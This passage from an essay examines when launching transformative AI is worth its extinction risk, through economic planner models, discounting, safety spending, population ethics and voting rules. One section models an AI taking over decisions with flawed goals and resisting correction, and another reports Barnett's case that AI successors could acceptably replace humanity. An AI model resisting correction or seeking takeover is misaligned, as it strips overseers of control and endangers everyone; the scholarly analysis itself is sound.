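In the main model, if γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises the acceptable risk far more than any amount of wealth does. With 10% growth, the lower death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% if γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if γ is 3.

Extra money is worth less and less to someone who is already comfortable, while an extra year of comfortable life is worth about as much as the year before it. Jones's planner discounts the future at 1% a year and assumes a 1% chance of dying each year, so an endless stream of equally good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times as much as one year today. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 75% chance of 67 is worth about the same as a certain 50, so longer lives alone would justify a 25% risk. The same effect produces the high thresholds in Bostrom's life-expectancy model, although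 discounting makes it considerably weaker here.

A purely selfish person who discounted her own future at 1% a year would get the same figures as Jones, so the 25% doesn't depend on counting extra people. Extra people do enter Jones's calculation, which adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date and holds the birth rate fixed. Fewer deaths then mean an ever larger population, and some of the gain comes from there being more people.

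The size of the population matters much more when the planner hardly discounts the future. In the case of unlimited wealth and a γ of 2, Jones cuts the discount rate enough to make the distant future count heavily. The acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives, but rises from about 30% to 91% with them, because the planner gives great weight to a population that grows faster forever. In a less extreme example from Jones, the number of births stays the same and lifespans double, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50%. The pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) tried other ways of valuing population growth in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* and got limits from 8% to 52%.

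These cutoffs are for a choice between AI now and no AI ever, and Jones says they apply once safety work can't lower the risk any further. He concedes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that a planner who thought extinction was worse than that might accept less risk.

### Why Growiec and Prettner's planner is more cautious

Growiec and Prettner consider more ways for things to go wrong. In their account, transformative AI may or may not arrive, and if it arrives it may or may not take over the important decisions from humans. If it does take over, its goals may conflict with human flourishing from the start. Even if they don't, they may turn out to be flawed later, and the AI may resist correction. Writing p₁ to p₄ for the probabilities of arrival, takeover, bad goals and resistance to correction, they get

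p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who gave each step a 50% chance would arrive at a p(doom) of about 19%.

They then compare a world growing at 1.75% a year without an AI takeover to one growing at 5% to 40% with it. They try values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and discount rates from 0.2% to 5% a year. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30%. The planner then accepts a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If the danger instead keeps rising as people get richer, the planner refuses to develop the technology. Lowering γ to 1 raises the acceptable immediate risk to 45%, and lowering it to 0.7 makes any risk short of certainty acceptable. Raising γ to 2 reduces the acceptable risk to roughly 0.001%.

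Jones's planner with the same γ of 2 accepted a risk of 4.9%, thousands of times as much. In both papers, a ceiling on utility makes the planner cautious, but the papers differ on how close people already are to that ceiling. Jones infers this from the value of life, which puts the average American's utility at 6 out of a possible 7. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence and set utility to zero at that level. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which with a γ of 1.5 gives them 99.5% of the maximum possible utility, so they have almost nothing to gain from taking the risk.

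The acceptable risk of 0.28% depends on a subsistence level that is hard to believe. If average consumption is $40,000 a year, it implies that a person could subsist on 85 cents a year. Setting today's consumption at a hundred times subsistence, with the rest of the formula unchanged, raises the acceptable risk to about 6%. The general lesson about bounded utility still holds, but 0.28% is too sensitive to this assumption to serve as a safety standard.

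The papers also differ in how they treat longer lives, which Growiec and Prettner leave out of their main results. They accept that an AI which reduced other dangers would make the gamble more attractive, but reply that extinction from asteroids, pandemics and war is far less likely than extinction from AI. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Jones, because the gain in his model comes from preventing ordinary deaths, which take about 1% of people each year without threatening humanity's survival.

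Growiec and Prettner's other main result is how much consumption the planner would give up for safety if AI is coming anyway. Even with a γ of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of everyone's consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is consistent with the planner's willingness to run a 45% risk, because both results follow from the enormous value of success. A planner who expects a wonderful future will accept a large risk if that is the only way to reach it, but will also sacrifice a lot to remove the risk when that is possible. The sacrifice is also smaller than it sounds, since an economy growing at 30% a year would make up for it in about seven years.

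At the same growth and discount rates, the planner would still pay about a quarter of consumption to eliminate a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk of extinction after 50 years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. This result is stronger than their cutoffs because it holds even with a γ of 1, when the planner is willing to take large risks. But the figure is the most the planner would pay for complete safety, which may not be achievable at any price.

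### Whose impatience counts

Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight solely because it comes later, not because later people are expected to be richer or because the benefit may never arrive. At a rate of 3% a year, a benefit 100 years away keeps about 5% of its weight.

In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, the planner would even accept certain extinction, provided it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after that date carries 0.28% of the total weight, so losing it all for certain is no worse than a 0.28% chance of losing everything today. At a rate of 0.2%, extinction would have to come at least about 3,570 years after the takeover. The choice of rate largely determines how much weight the planner gives to people alive in 2300, who have no say in it.

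The usual argument for using the public's own rate is Marglin's democratic one, that a government should care no more about the future than its citizens do. An official who overrules them makes them bear the burden of her own moral views. A planner with no time preference might also demand huge sacrifices from people today for descendants who will probably be much richer.

On the other side, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and came merely from weakness of imagination. People are entitled to be impatient about their own lives, since someone who takes one holiday now instead of two next year bears the loss herself. But that doesn't entitle her to decide that another person's life matters less because that person will be born later. Growiec and Prettner also mention short-sightedness and the fear of one's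 own death among the causes of the discount rate that economists observe. Fear of death is a good reason for an individual to enjoy things early, but society will still exist after she dies.

This seems right to me for later generations, and it doesn't weaken the democratic argument where today's citizens will live to enjoy the benefits.

A lower discount rate can make the planner accept more risk or less, depending on γ. In Growiec and Prettner's results for 30% growth, cutting the rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 34% to 88% if γ is 1, because a patient planner gives more weight to the later gains from growth. If γ is 1.5, the same cut lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%, because extra wealth then adds very little to welfare and patience mostly increases the value of the future that extinction would destroy.

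### Combining the preferences of several generations

Even a planner who wanted to follow the public's discount rate would find that people have different rates. Suppose half of them discount the future at 1% a year and half at 5%. If the planner averages the weights they give to each date, the result is equivalent to a rate of 3% over the next year but only about 1.7% over the next century. The planner will then keep changing its mind. For example, it might schedule a long and costly safety pause for the 2060s, then want to cut it short when the 2060s arrive.

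The economist Graciela Chichilnisky objected to constant discounting for a different reason in "An Axiomatic Approach to Sustainable Development" (1996). She calls a rule a "dictatorship of the present" if, whenever it ranks one future above another, there is some date after which nothing that happens could reverse the ranking. Discounting at any constant positive rate is such a dictatorship when utility is bounded. At 3%, everything more than 1,000 years from now gets about a ten-trillionth of the total weight. She also rejects a dictatorship of the future, in which the fate of the first generations never matters. Her own rule adds a term for how things turn out in the very long run. Under this rule there may be no best plan, because the planner can often do slightly better by favouring the present a little longer before turning to the long run.

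Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke keep constant discounting but change whose preferences the planner consults. In "Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto" (2018), they require the planner to agree whenever everyone in every generation prefers one policy to another, and to give some weight to everyone's preferences. They find that if the time horizon is long enough, the planner must generally be more patient than the most patient individual is about the long run.

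Suppose, for example, that people in every generation give the next generation 97% of the weight they give their own. A planner who consulted only the first generation would give the second generation 97% of the first's weight. But if the planner also gives some weight to what the second generation wants, that weight is added to the 97%, so the second generation counts for more than the first would have allowed.

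This is a good argument against adopting the present public's rate, but it doesn't establish how much lower the planner's rate should be. It also assumes that the later generations will exist, so it offers no guidance on the preferences of contingent people.

### What present citizens would pay for safety

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments can largely avoid these disputes when deciding how much to spend on preventing catastrophes. Their chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending than governments now undertake, even if it counts only the lives of present citizens. The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million a life, a figure American agencies commonly use, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk that they all die would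 be worth $3.4 trillion.

Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that comes to more than 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

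How much a government should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his baseline case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, of which spending could remove up to half. He assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year, although it is zero in a third of them.

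Jones's baseline figure of 15.8% of GDP a year is hard to reconcile with his own valuation. He estimates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158%. His model appears to count the benefits of ten years of safety spending but the cost of only one. If it counted the cost of all ten, the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero. With a 5% risk and the same other assumptions, it would be about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so heavy spending may well still be justified. But that would require a risk larger than 1%, or safety work more effective than he assumes, and nobody has good evidence about how effective such work would be.

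In lecture slides from October 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones makes the more modest claim that $100 billion, about a third of 1% of American GDP, is easy to justify. He also notes that AI companies don't bear the full cost of the risks they impose on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety.

Shulman and Thornley don't want a democracy to spend much more on safety than its citizens' own valuations justify. A government that gave full weight to everyone who might ever live could impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for tiny reductions in extinction risk, and voters could reasonably object. They would allow some additional spending to reflect citizens' actual concern for later generations. They think this policy would achieve nearly as much safety as a far more demanding one.

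A cost-benefit analysis limited to present citizens is plausibly an adequate guide to safety spending, because present and future people both gain from that spending and differ mainly over how much is enough. It is a much less plausible guide to the decision to launch. The analysis would also count the longer lives that present citizens hope to get from AI, and on Jones's figures those could justify a 25% chance of extinction. A government could therefore fund safety research generously and still take a risk that its citizens' descendants would have strong reason to refuse.

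## People who may never exist, and the wish that humanity continue

If launching a transformative AI kills everyone, the people who die lose the years they would otherwise have lived. It is hard to say what their descendants lose, because they will never exist. Some philosophers conclude that these missing generations give us no reason to avoid extinction. Others think those generations matter far more than the eight billion people alive now.

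### Whether someone who never exists can lose anything

A person who never exists never has preferences, so nobody can frustrate them. She never has interests either. A newborn does, long before she has opinions, because she exists and people can help or hurt her.

Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) is the classic defence of this position. Critics had objected that utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much happiness as possible, would oblige everyone to have as many happy children as they could. Narveson answered that a utilitarian must be able to say for whose sake a duty exists. He argued that having a happy child does not make the child happier than she was before, because she did not exist, so it benefits no one unless it makes somebody else happier.

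Narveson illustrated this with the imaginary kingdom of Fervia. The king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because a city of very happy Martians will join the country. The average does go up, but none of the existing Fervians is any happier, and they would rightly feel cheated. In Narveson's view, a couple who claim to increase the general happiness by having a happy child are making the king's mistake. He also compared having children to making promises. We have a duty to keep the promises we make, but no duty to make as many as possible just so we can keep them.

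He concluded from this argument that there was no moral point in the existence of a human race as such. He considered a preference for a universe with people in it a matter of taste. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had asked readers to compare a universe of one million happy beings with one of two million equally happy beings. Smart preferred the larger universe, though he admitted he wouldn't know how to argue with someone who didn't.

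Narveson is right that nobody in the smaller universe is missing anything. But people horrified by the thought of human extinction don't usually regard their horror as a taste, and would expect an argument before agreeing that it is one.

### Happy lives and miserable lives

Narveson did think that a couple have a duty not to have a child if they know she would live in constant pain. Philosophers call this combination of views the procreation asymmetry. We have no reason to create a person merely because she would be happy, but a strong reason not to create one who would be miserable. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* uses "happy" for someone whose life is worth living and "miserable" for someone whose life is not.

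Most people think it is wrong to have a child who will be miserable, but not wrong to decline to have one who would be happy. These views are surprisingly hard to defend together, because if existing can't be better for a child than never existing, it presumably can't be worse for her either. Narveson's solution depends on how people break duties. A duty to relieve suffering is a duty to help anyone who is suffering, so a person can break it only if someone actually suffers. A couple who have a miserable child create such a person, whereas a couple who have no child leave nobody whose happiness they have neglected.

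This asymmetry seems to imply that humanity's painless extinction would be better than its survival. Suppose a thousand people will live after us, of whom 999 will be happy and one will be in agony all her life. If the happy lives give us no reason to bring this future about, and the miserable life gives us a reason not to, then for the sake of later people it would be better if humanity died out. The same reasoning applies to any realistic future, since it will contain some miserable lives. Defenders of the asymmetry usually reply that happiness can offset misery without being a reason to create anyone, just as keeping a promise makes it fine to have made it but doesn't give anyone a reason to make more promises. This reply avoids the conclusion that extinction would be better, but it still gives us no reason to prefer a wonderful future to one with no people in it.

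Another difficulty arises when one choice follows another. Suppose one button creates a happy child and gives her neighbour an extra year of life. Pressing it looks like an improvement, since it benefits the neighbour and harms nobody. A second button takes that year away from the neighbour and gives the child ten more, which also looks like an improvement now that she exists. Pressing both leaves the neighbour where he started and adds a happy child, so if each step makes things better, creating her does too. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can reply that the first step is an improvement only if the second is not going to follow. *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* rejects the asymmetry and concludes that it is good to make happy people.

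### The non-identity problem

Someone who gives no weight to people who would never be born because of extinction could still object to a rash launch that leaves later people badly off. If a developer launched ten years too early, and nobody died but the AI ran the world harshly and badly for centuries, the people living in 2250 could surely complain.

Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), explained why this is harder than it looks. He began with a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people. None of them had been born when the technician skipped the check, but he plainly harmed them, because they would have been born anyway and would have been safe from the leak if he had done his job.

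Parfit then imagined a community that chooses a risky energy policy because it will raise living standards for two hundred years. A similar disaster follows. Unlike the technician's laziness, the policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive their children. Parfit remarks that even British television closing down an hour early in 1974, because of a miners' strike, changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. After two centuries, no one alive would have existed under the safe policy. So as long as the victims' lives were worth living overall, the risky policy was not worse for any of them.

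Transformative AI would change people's lives at least as much as an energy policy would, so the people of 2250 would owe their existence to an early launch. If they complained about it, the developer could answer that a safer launch would have led to different people being born instead. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Parfit thought this answer failed, and supported his view with a choice between two medical programmes. One tests pregnant women for a condition that would handicap their children, and treats it. The other tests women who plan to conceive, and tells those with a different condition to delay conception for two months, until it goes away. Each programme would lead to 1,000 fewer handicapped children a year, but there is money for only one. The pregnancy programme makes particular children better off, while the other leads women to conceive different, healthy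 children instead. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, and anyone who agrees should not be persuaded by the developer's answer. He was sure there was some objection to the risky policy, and was inclined to think it as strong as the objection to the technician.

Other philosophers still think an act can be wrong only if it has a victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes several ways they try to identify one. Some argue that an act can harm or wrong a person without leaving her worse off than she would have been. Someone born under an AI tyranny might be glad to be alive and still say that its makers had wronged her. Others drop the requirement of a victim and criticise the motives or character of the person who made the choice.

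These answers apply much less well to people who never exist. Parfit's two medical programmes lead to the same number of births, so one can compare the children born under each. A failed launch leaves no later people, so nobody's life is worse than the lives other people would have had. To count the missing generations as a loss, one has to believe that it is better for good lives to exist than not.

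### Astronomical waste

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom worked out a consequence of that belief. He estimated that each century of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies would forfeit about 10^38 potential lives, assuming human minds could run on computers powered by its stars.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of what humanity could achieve, while extinction wastes all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, since ten million years is 1% of a billion. He recognised that speed matters much more if only existing people count, because they might die before the benefits arrive. His 2026 calculations count only existing people.

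*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, a short forum post, compares launching AGI today with a 50% chance of extinction to launching it in 70 years with a 1% chance. A woman of 55 might sensibly prefer the first for her own sake, but it would be much worse for later generations. A commenter objected that people are very bad at predicting anything more than about 20 years ahead, so we could ignore nearly all of those generations. That is reasonable advice about most policies, but not about extinction, because if humanity dies out this century, we can be certain that no one will be alive in 2300.

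A more serious objection is Shulman and Thornley's worry about extreme sacrifices by the present generation. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* points out that total utilitarianism would require us to let every living person bear enormous burdens to secure a future with 10^40 happy people, even if there would otherwise be 10^20. Pummer rejects that requirement, along with any view on which we must create people just because they would be happy, but accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction. Many people would like to hold these views together, but they then need another explanation of why extinction matters.

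### Total, average and critical-level rules

The weight given to later lives depends on the rule for adding them up. Suppose only ten people are alive. If they wait, each has 60 years left, and there is a 95% chance that a thousand later people will live for 100 years each. If they launch now, there is an 80% chance that the ten will live for another 400 years each and the thousand will live for 100 years each. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once and nobody else ever lives. The table gives the expected years of life from each choice.

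| Rule | Waiting | Launching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count present people only | 600 | 3,200 | Launch |
| Total of all lives | 95,600 | 83,200 | Wait |
| Average per person | 98 | 82 | Wait |
| Critical level of 90 years | 10,100 | 11,200 | Launch |

The total rule adds up everyone's years and counts a later year the same as a present one. Its best-known problem is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A thousand people who each live 100 excellent years have 100,000 years between them. Ten million people whose lives are barely worth living, each containing only one week's more good than bad, have a combined surplus of ten million weeks, or about 190,000 years. The total rule therefore ranks the crowded world as better. Most philosophers agree with Parfit that this is hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that some deny it is repugnant,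 and others argue that almost every credible theory leads to some version of it.

Averaging avoids this result but creates a worse one. If the launch succeeds and nobody has more children, the ten survivors live for an average of 400 years. Adding a thousand people who live for 100 happy years brings the average down to about 103. The average rule therefore implies that humanity should stop having children, even though the new people would be happy and take nothing from the others.

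On a critical-level rule, a later life adds value only to the extent that it exceeds a certain level. If the level is c years, a life of 100 years adds 100 − c. The two choices are then worth

waiting: 600 + 950 × (100 − c)

launching: 3,200 + 800 × (100 − c)

and they are equal when c is about 83. At a level of 82 the ten people should wait, and at 84 they should launch. Nobody has an argument precise enough to choose between 82 and 84.

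A critical level is an unreliable compromise between counting later people fully and ignoring them, because the result also depends on how many later people there are. With a million of them instead of a thousand, the ten should wait unless the level is above 99.98 years. If each later life adds anything at all, enough of them will outweigh anything that happens to the ten. If the level is above 100 years, each of those lives makes the world worse, and the ten should hope that humanity dies out after them.

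A high critical level also has ugly consequences. At a level of 83 years, creating a thousand people who each live 80 happy years subtracts 3,000 years from the total. Creating one person in lifelong torment, whose life scores minus 100, subtracts only 183, which makes it better to create the tormented person than the thousand happy ones. Lowering the level makes such cases less common but brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion, because a huge population with lives just above the level can outweigh a smaller one with excellent lives.

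Another view is that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, as long as their wellbeing falls within a wide range. The philosopher John Broome considers this intuition clearly false. Suppose a world where Ann has 50 good years and a world where she has 80 are each exactly as good as a world without her. The two would then be equally good, but the one where she has 80 is obviously better. A defender could reply that a world with Ann is not better, worse or exactly as good as one without her. Broome answers that this kind of neutrality can stop real harms from making the outcome worse. If adding Ann also slightly injures someone else, the combined result may still be neither better nor worse, though the injury was plainly bad.

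### Why extinction would be bad

People who agree that extinction would be terrible can disagree about why. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of Going Extinct from the state of Being Extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths the process involves. On further-loss views, it is also bad that nobody lives afterwards, or that art, science and morality end. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better than ours, usually because people suffer so much or do so much damage to other living things.

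Parfit held a further-loss view. He thought the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. Someone with an equivalence view would think killing everyone is worse than killing 99% only because of the extra 1% of deaths.

Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, by good arguments and without coercion, to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. People who hold an equivalence view would find nothing to regret, those who hold a further-loss view would see an enormous tragedy, and pro-extinctionists would consider the outcome very good. If the superintelligence killed everyone instead, nearly all of them would be appalled, though pro-extinctionists would still think things were better once everyone was dead.

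Torres mostly favours the equivalence view and doubts that AI will kill everyone, but insists that such a catastrophe would be unimaginably bad. It would also cause anyone who saw it coming a kind of suffering that ordinary disasters don't, since people could no longer comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

The disagreement matters a great deal when deciding whether to launch transformative AI. On an equivalence view, decision-makers need only compare the expected deaths from a launch with the deaths a delay would cause, but on a further-loss view, that comparison may omit most of what is at stake.

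Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a political philosopher, reached something like an equivalence view through contractualism, which asks what people could reasonably reject. In a 2017 paper she considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, cause living people to suffer or die, and traumatise them psychologically. She argued that contractualists can accept only the last two, which concern the living, so nobody could reasonably object to extinction if it had no unwanted effects on anyone alive.

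Others have replied that contractualism doesn't force this conclusion. If existing can benefit a person, a possibility Parfit took seriously, then she might have a claim to exist. But this seems to imply too much, since a couple who stopped at two children would have to justify themselves to every other child they might have had.

Johann Frick argues for preserving humanity without giving claims to merely possible people. In his view, humanity has value in itself, and the right response to that value is to keep humanity going. Similarly, someone who loves a language wants it to survive, but doesn't necessarily want it to have as many speakers as possible. This view gives us a reason to avoid extinction without implying that a future with 10^40 people is better than one with 10^20. It doesn't specify how many present lives we should be willing to risk for humanity's survival.

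### Wishes about other people's existence

People alive today may also want humanity to continue. That wish already exists, so even someone who rejects the claims of possible people could take it into account.

Ronald Dworkin gave a reason to leave such wishes out. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what others get. If a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre counts the votes of people who never swim but admire athletes, every swimmer's preference gets extra weight. Worse, if officials count racists' wish that scarce medicine go to white patients, black patients lose out because other people think less of them. Dworkin concluded that a utilitarian who claims to treat people as equals should ignore external preferences.

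The wish that humanity continue is an external preference, at least on its face, because it concerns whether other people will live. The worry that external preferences give some people extra weight applies if later people's interests already count, because adding our wish for them to exist would count the same lives twice. But if later people have no weight of their own, nobody is counted twice, and present people's wishes may be the only way later people's existence can count at all.

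The worry about prejudice is harder to answer. If officials count the wish for descendants, they would apparently also have to count a wish that those descendants belong to one nation or religion. They could exclude wishes based on contempt, but then they would be judging which preferences deserve to count, and could no longer claim to be simply giving people what they want.

Part of the wish is personal anyway. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres discusses, argues that to value something is partly to want it to last, and that if people knew humanity was about to end, much of what they do would lose its point. A scientist working on a disease might give up if she knew nobody would be around to benefit from a cure. Her life would then go worse, and Dworkin's argument gives no reason to ignore that. But this is a weak objection to a launch that kills everyone without warning, because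 nobody would live long enough to despair. The scientist's work would still come to nothing, but philosophers disagree about whether something that happens after a person's death can be bad for her.

### AI successors

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, argues that the usual case for delaying AI isn't really utilitarian. As he describes it, the case is that extinction would destroy almost all future value, so even a small reduction in its probability outweighs a long delay, and that delaying AI gives researchers time to make it safer, so we should delay.

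Barnett objects that an AI takeover is unlike an asteroid. An asteroid might leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that replaced humanity could build one of their own and live good lives in it. A utilitarian who cares about well-being, regardless of who has it, has no automatic reason to prefer human descendants. He compares the change to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. He still thinks killing everyone now alive would be a moral disaster. But if that is the main objection to a takeover, he says, we must also consider the living people AI-driven medicine could save. He concludes that many supporters of delay are relying on a special attachment to the human species.

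Torres remarks that people who all say they want to prevent human extinction may want very different things, because they disagree about what "human" means. Bostrom, Torres points out, has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence built on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend longtermism, use "human" to include non-biological descendants of comparable moral status. On these definitions, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction.

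Barnett accepts that utilitarians could argue for delay by claiming that AI successors would lack consciousness or have worse values than ours. He says that they rarely make this case, and that AI successors might equally turn out to be better than us. A critic answered that he could not simply call his opponents speciesists and shift the burden of proof to them, because we know that people can enjoy their lives but don't know whether a future AI could.

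In the earlier example, suppose that whenever humanity dies out, a thousand AI successors live for 100 years each in place of the later people. Under the total rule, the ten people should then launch if a successor's life is worth more than about 83% as much as a human life. With a million later people and a million successors, it would have to be worth more than 99.98% as much. If the future population were very large, the rule would favour waiting if the successors' lives were expected to be worse than ours by almost any amount. If their lives were likely to be better than ours, the same rule would make a takeover desirable. Barnett is therefore right that the utilitarian case for delay needs a premise about AI successors. But his alternative also needs one, and suspending judgement does not provide it.

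Several critics said they cared more about a human future. One argued that we share genes and culture with the next generation and so can expect it to value much of what we value, whereas an AI civilisation might care about none of it. The critic also said that people now alive have inherited obligations and have no right to hand over their descendants' influence to machines. Barnett replied that people will shape future AI systems through training and human data. That might give the systems some of our values, but people worry about an AI takeover in large part because developers struggle to do this reliably.

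Another critic compared humanity to a couple who can have either a baby or a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot would suffer by not existing, but the couple wants the baby, and that is reason enough to choose it. On this view, present people may prefer human descendants without being unfair to AI systems that don't exist. Someone else objected that this ignores how the successors' lives would go. If either humans or AI systems will inhabit the future, even someone who sees no value in creating happy beings has reason to care which would have more unfulfilled desires. The choice then resembles the one between Parfit's medical programmes, provided that AI systems can have desires that matter morally.

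### How strongly people want humanity to continue

Barnett doubts that the wish for human descendants is strong enough to justify a long delay. He argues that if people cared much more about humanity's future than about their own lives, they would save most of their income for later generations. Instead, they spend most of it on themselves and their families, and leave little to anyone beyond their own children.

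The critic who had described the couple replied that saving money does almost nothing to prevent extinction. Someone who doesn't save for the year 2500 may care a great deal about it but know that her savings wouldn't make any difference. This reply is convincing, because low savings are at least as much evidence that people feel powerless as that they are indifferent. The critic also mentioned the film *Children of Men*, in which nobody can have children any more. Audiences find its world deeply depressing, even though nobody dies from the infertility.

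Barnett proposed a different test, a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets 100 years of utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone has two hellish years and dies in pain, but new humans replace them. He expects most people to prefer the first, and they probably would. But the second is about as bad as he could make it, so their preference would show only that the wish for humanity to continue has a limit. Someone could choose the utopia and still be willing to give up ten years of her life to prevent extinction.

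His other argument compares the deaths a pause would prevent with the deaths it would cause. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and a ten-year pause would halve it. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause, and he assumes that AI-enabled medicine would have saved them. For the average person, the pause would remove a 1% risk of death and add a risk of about 8%. His opponent conceded that, if future lives counted for nothing, a pause would fail this test if it reduced the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected a larger reduction. Barnett's estimate of the deaths caused by a pause is also too high, because even a friendly superintelligence would need time to develop treatments and get them to everyone.

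The critic who objected to the savings argument thought the result would be predictable if people could vote on trading a significantly higher chance of extinction for a few extra years of life, but that is also a guess. A vote on launching AI wouldn't show how much people value humanity's survival either, because a failed launch would also kill the voters, who might oppose it only to save themselves. A pollster could separate the two motives by asking how many years of their own lives people would give up to prevent an extinction that would happen only after everyone now alive had died.

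## Rules for combining conflicting preferences about risk

People now alive would disagree about when to launch transformative AI even if each of them cared only about living as long as possible. Suppose Ruth, Martin and Lena have 10, 40 and 60 years left without a launch. On Bostrom's life-expectancy model, if the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the best launch date is 0.3 years away for Ruth, 9.4 for Martin and 12.7 for Lena. But the same date has to apply to all three. The table gives the years of life each could expect.

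| Wait before launch | Ruth | Martin | Lena | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 700 | 700 | 2,100 |
| 0.3 years | 701 | 717 | 718 | 2,136 |
| 5.9 years | 572 | 889 | 934 | 2,395 |
| 9.4 years | 451 | 910 | 983 | 2,344 |
| 12.7 years | 349 | 896 | 996 | 2,241 |

### Votes, totals, vetoes and priority

If the three vote on pairs of dates, 9.4 years beats every alternative. Martin and Lena prefer it to anything earlier, and Martin and Ruth prefer it to anything later. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle voter's favourite wins in this way if each voter has one favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it on either side.

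A majority vote requires no comparison between one person's gains and another's, but it gives no weight to how much anyone cares. Compared with a wait of 5.9 years, Ruth loses 121 expected years under the winning date, while Martin gains 21 and Lena gains 49, so Ruth is outvoted two to one. Nobody can gain by lying about her best date. If Lena claimed to want a wait of 40 years, Martin's date would still be the middle one and would still win.

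Maximizing the sum of everyone's expected years puts the best date at 5.9 years, because any later date takes more expected years from Ruth than it gives the other two. This assumes that a year is worth the same to whoever gets it. A planner could instead measure each person's prospects as a multiple of the years she would otherwise have had, so that doubling Ruth's 10 years counts as much as doubling Lena's 60. This change divides all of Ruth's figures by ten, which doesn't affect her own preferences, but the best date for the three of them together moves from 5.9 years to about 1.9. Their preferences alone therefore can't determine the total, and someone has to decide how to compare them.

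A veto avoids that decision. Each person can block any date she likes less than the status quo, so the outcome depends almost entirely on what the status quo is:

- If it is a world that never launches, nobody blocks any of these dates, because even 349 years is far better than Ruth's ten.
- If it is an immediate launch, Ruth blocks any wait longer than about eight months.
- If a treaty has already fixed a date between 0.3 and 12.7 years away, nobody can change it, because an earlier launch would be worse for Lena and a later one would be worse for Ruth.

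Under a veto, one person can block a large gain for someone else to avoid a small loss. Suppose the treaty sets the launch for 12.7 years from now and somebody proposes 12 instead. Lena could block the change to save about six months of her own life expectancy, even though the change would give Ruth another 20 years.

Giving priority to whoever has the least time left makes the best date earlier. If Ruth's expected years count double, the best wait drops from 5.9 years to about 3.8. If only the worst-off person counts, it drops to 0.3 years, because Ruth has the shortest life expectancy at every date after today. Growiec and Prettner call the last rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. Both rules assume that a planner can tell who is worst off, and here the planner judges this by the years people have left rather than by their whole lives.

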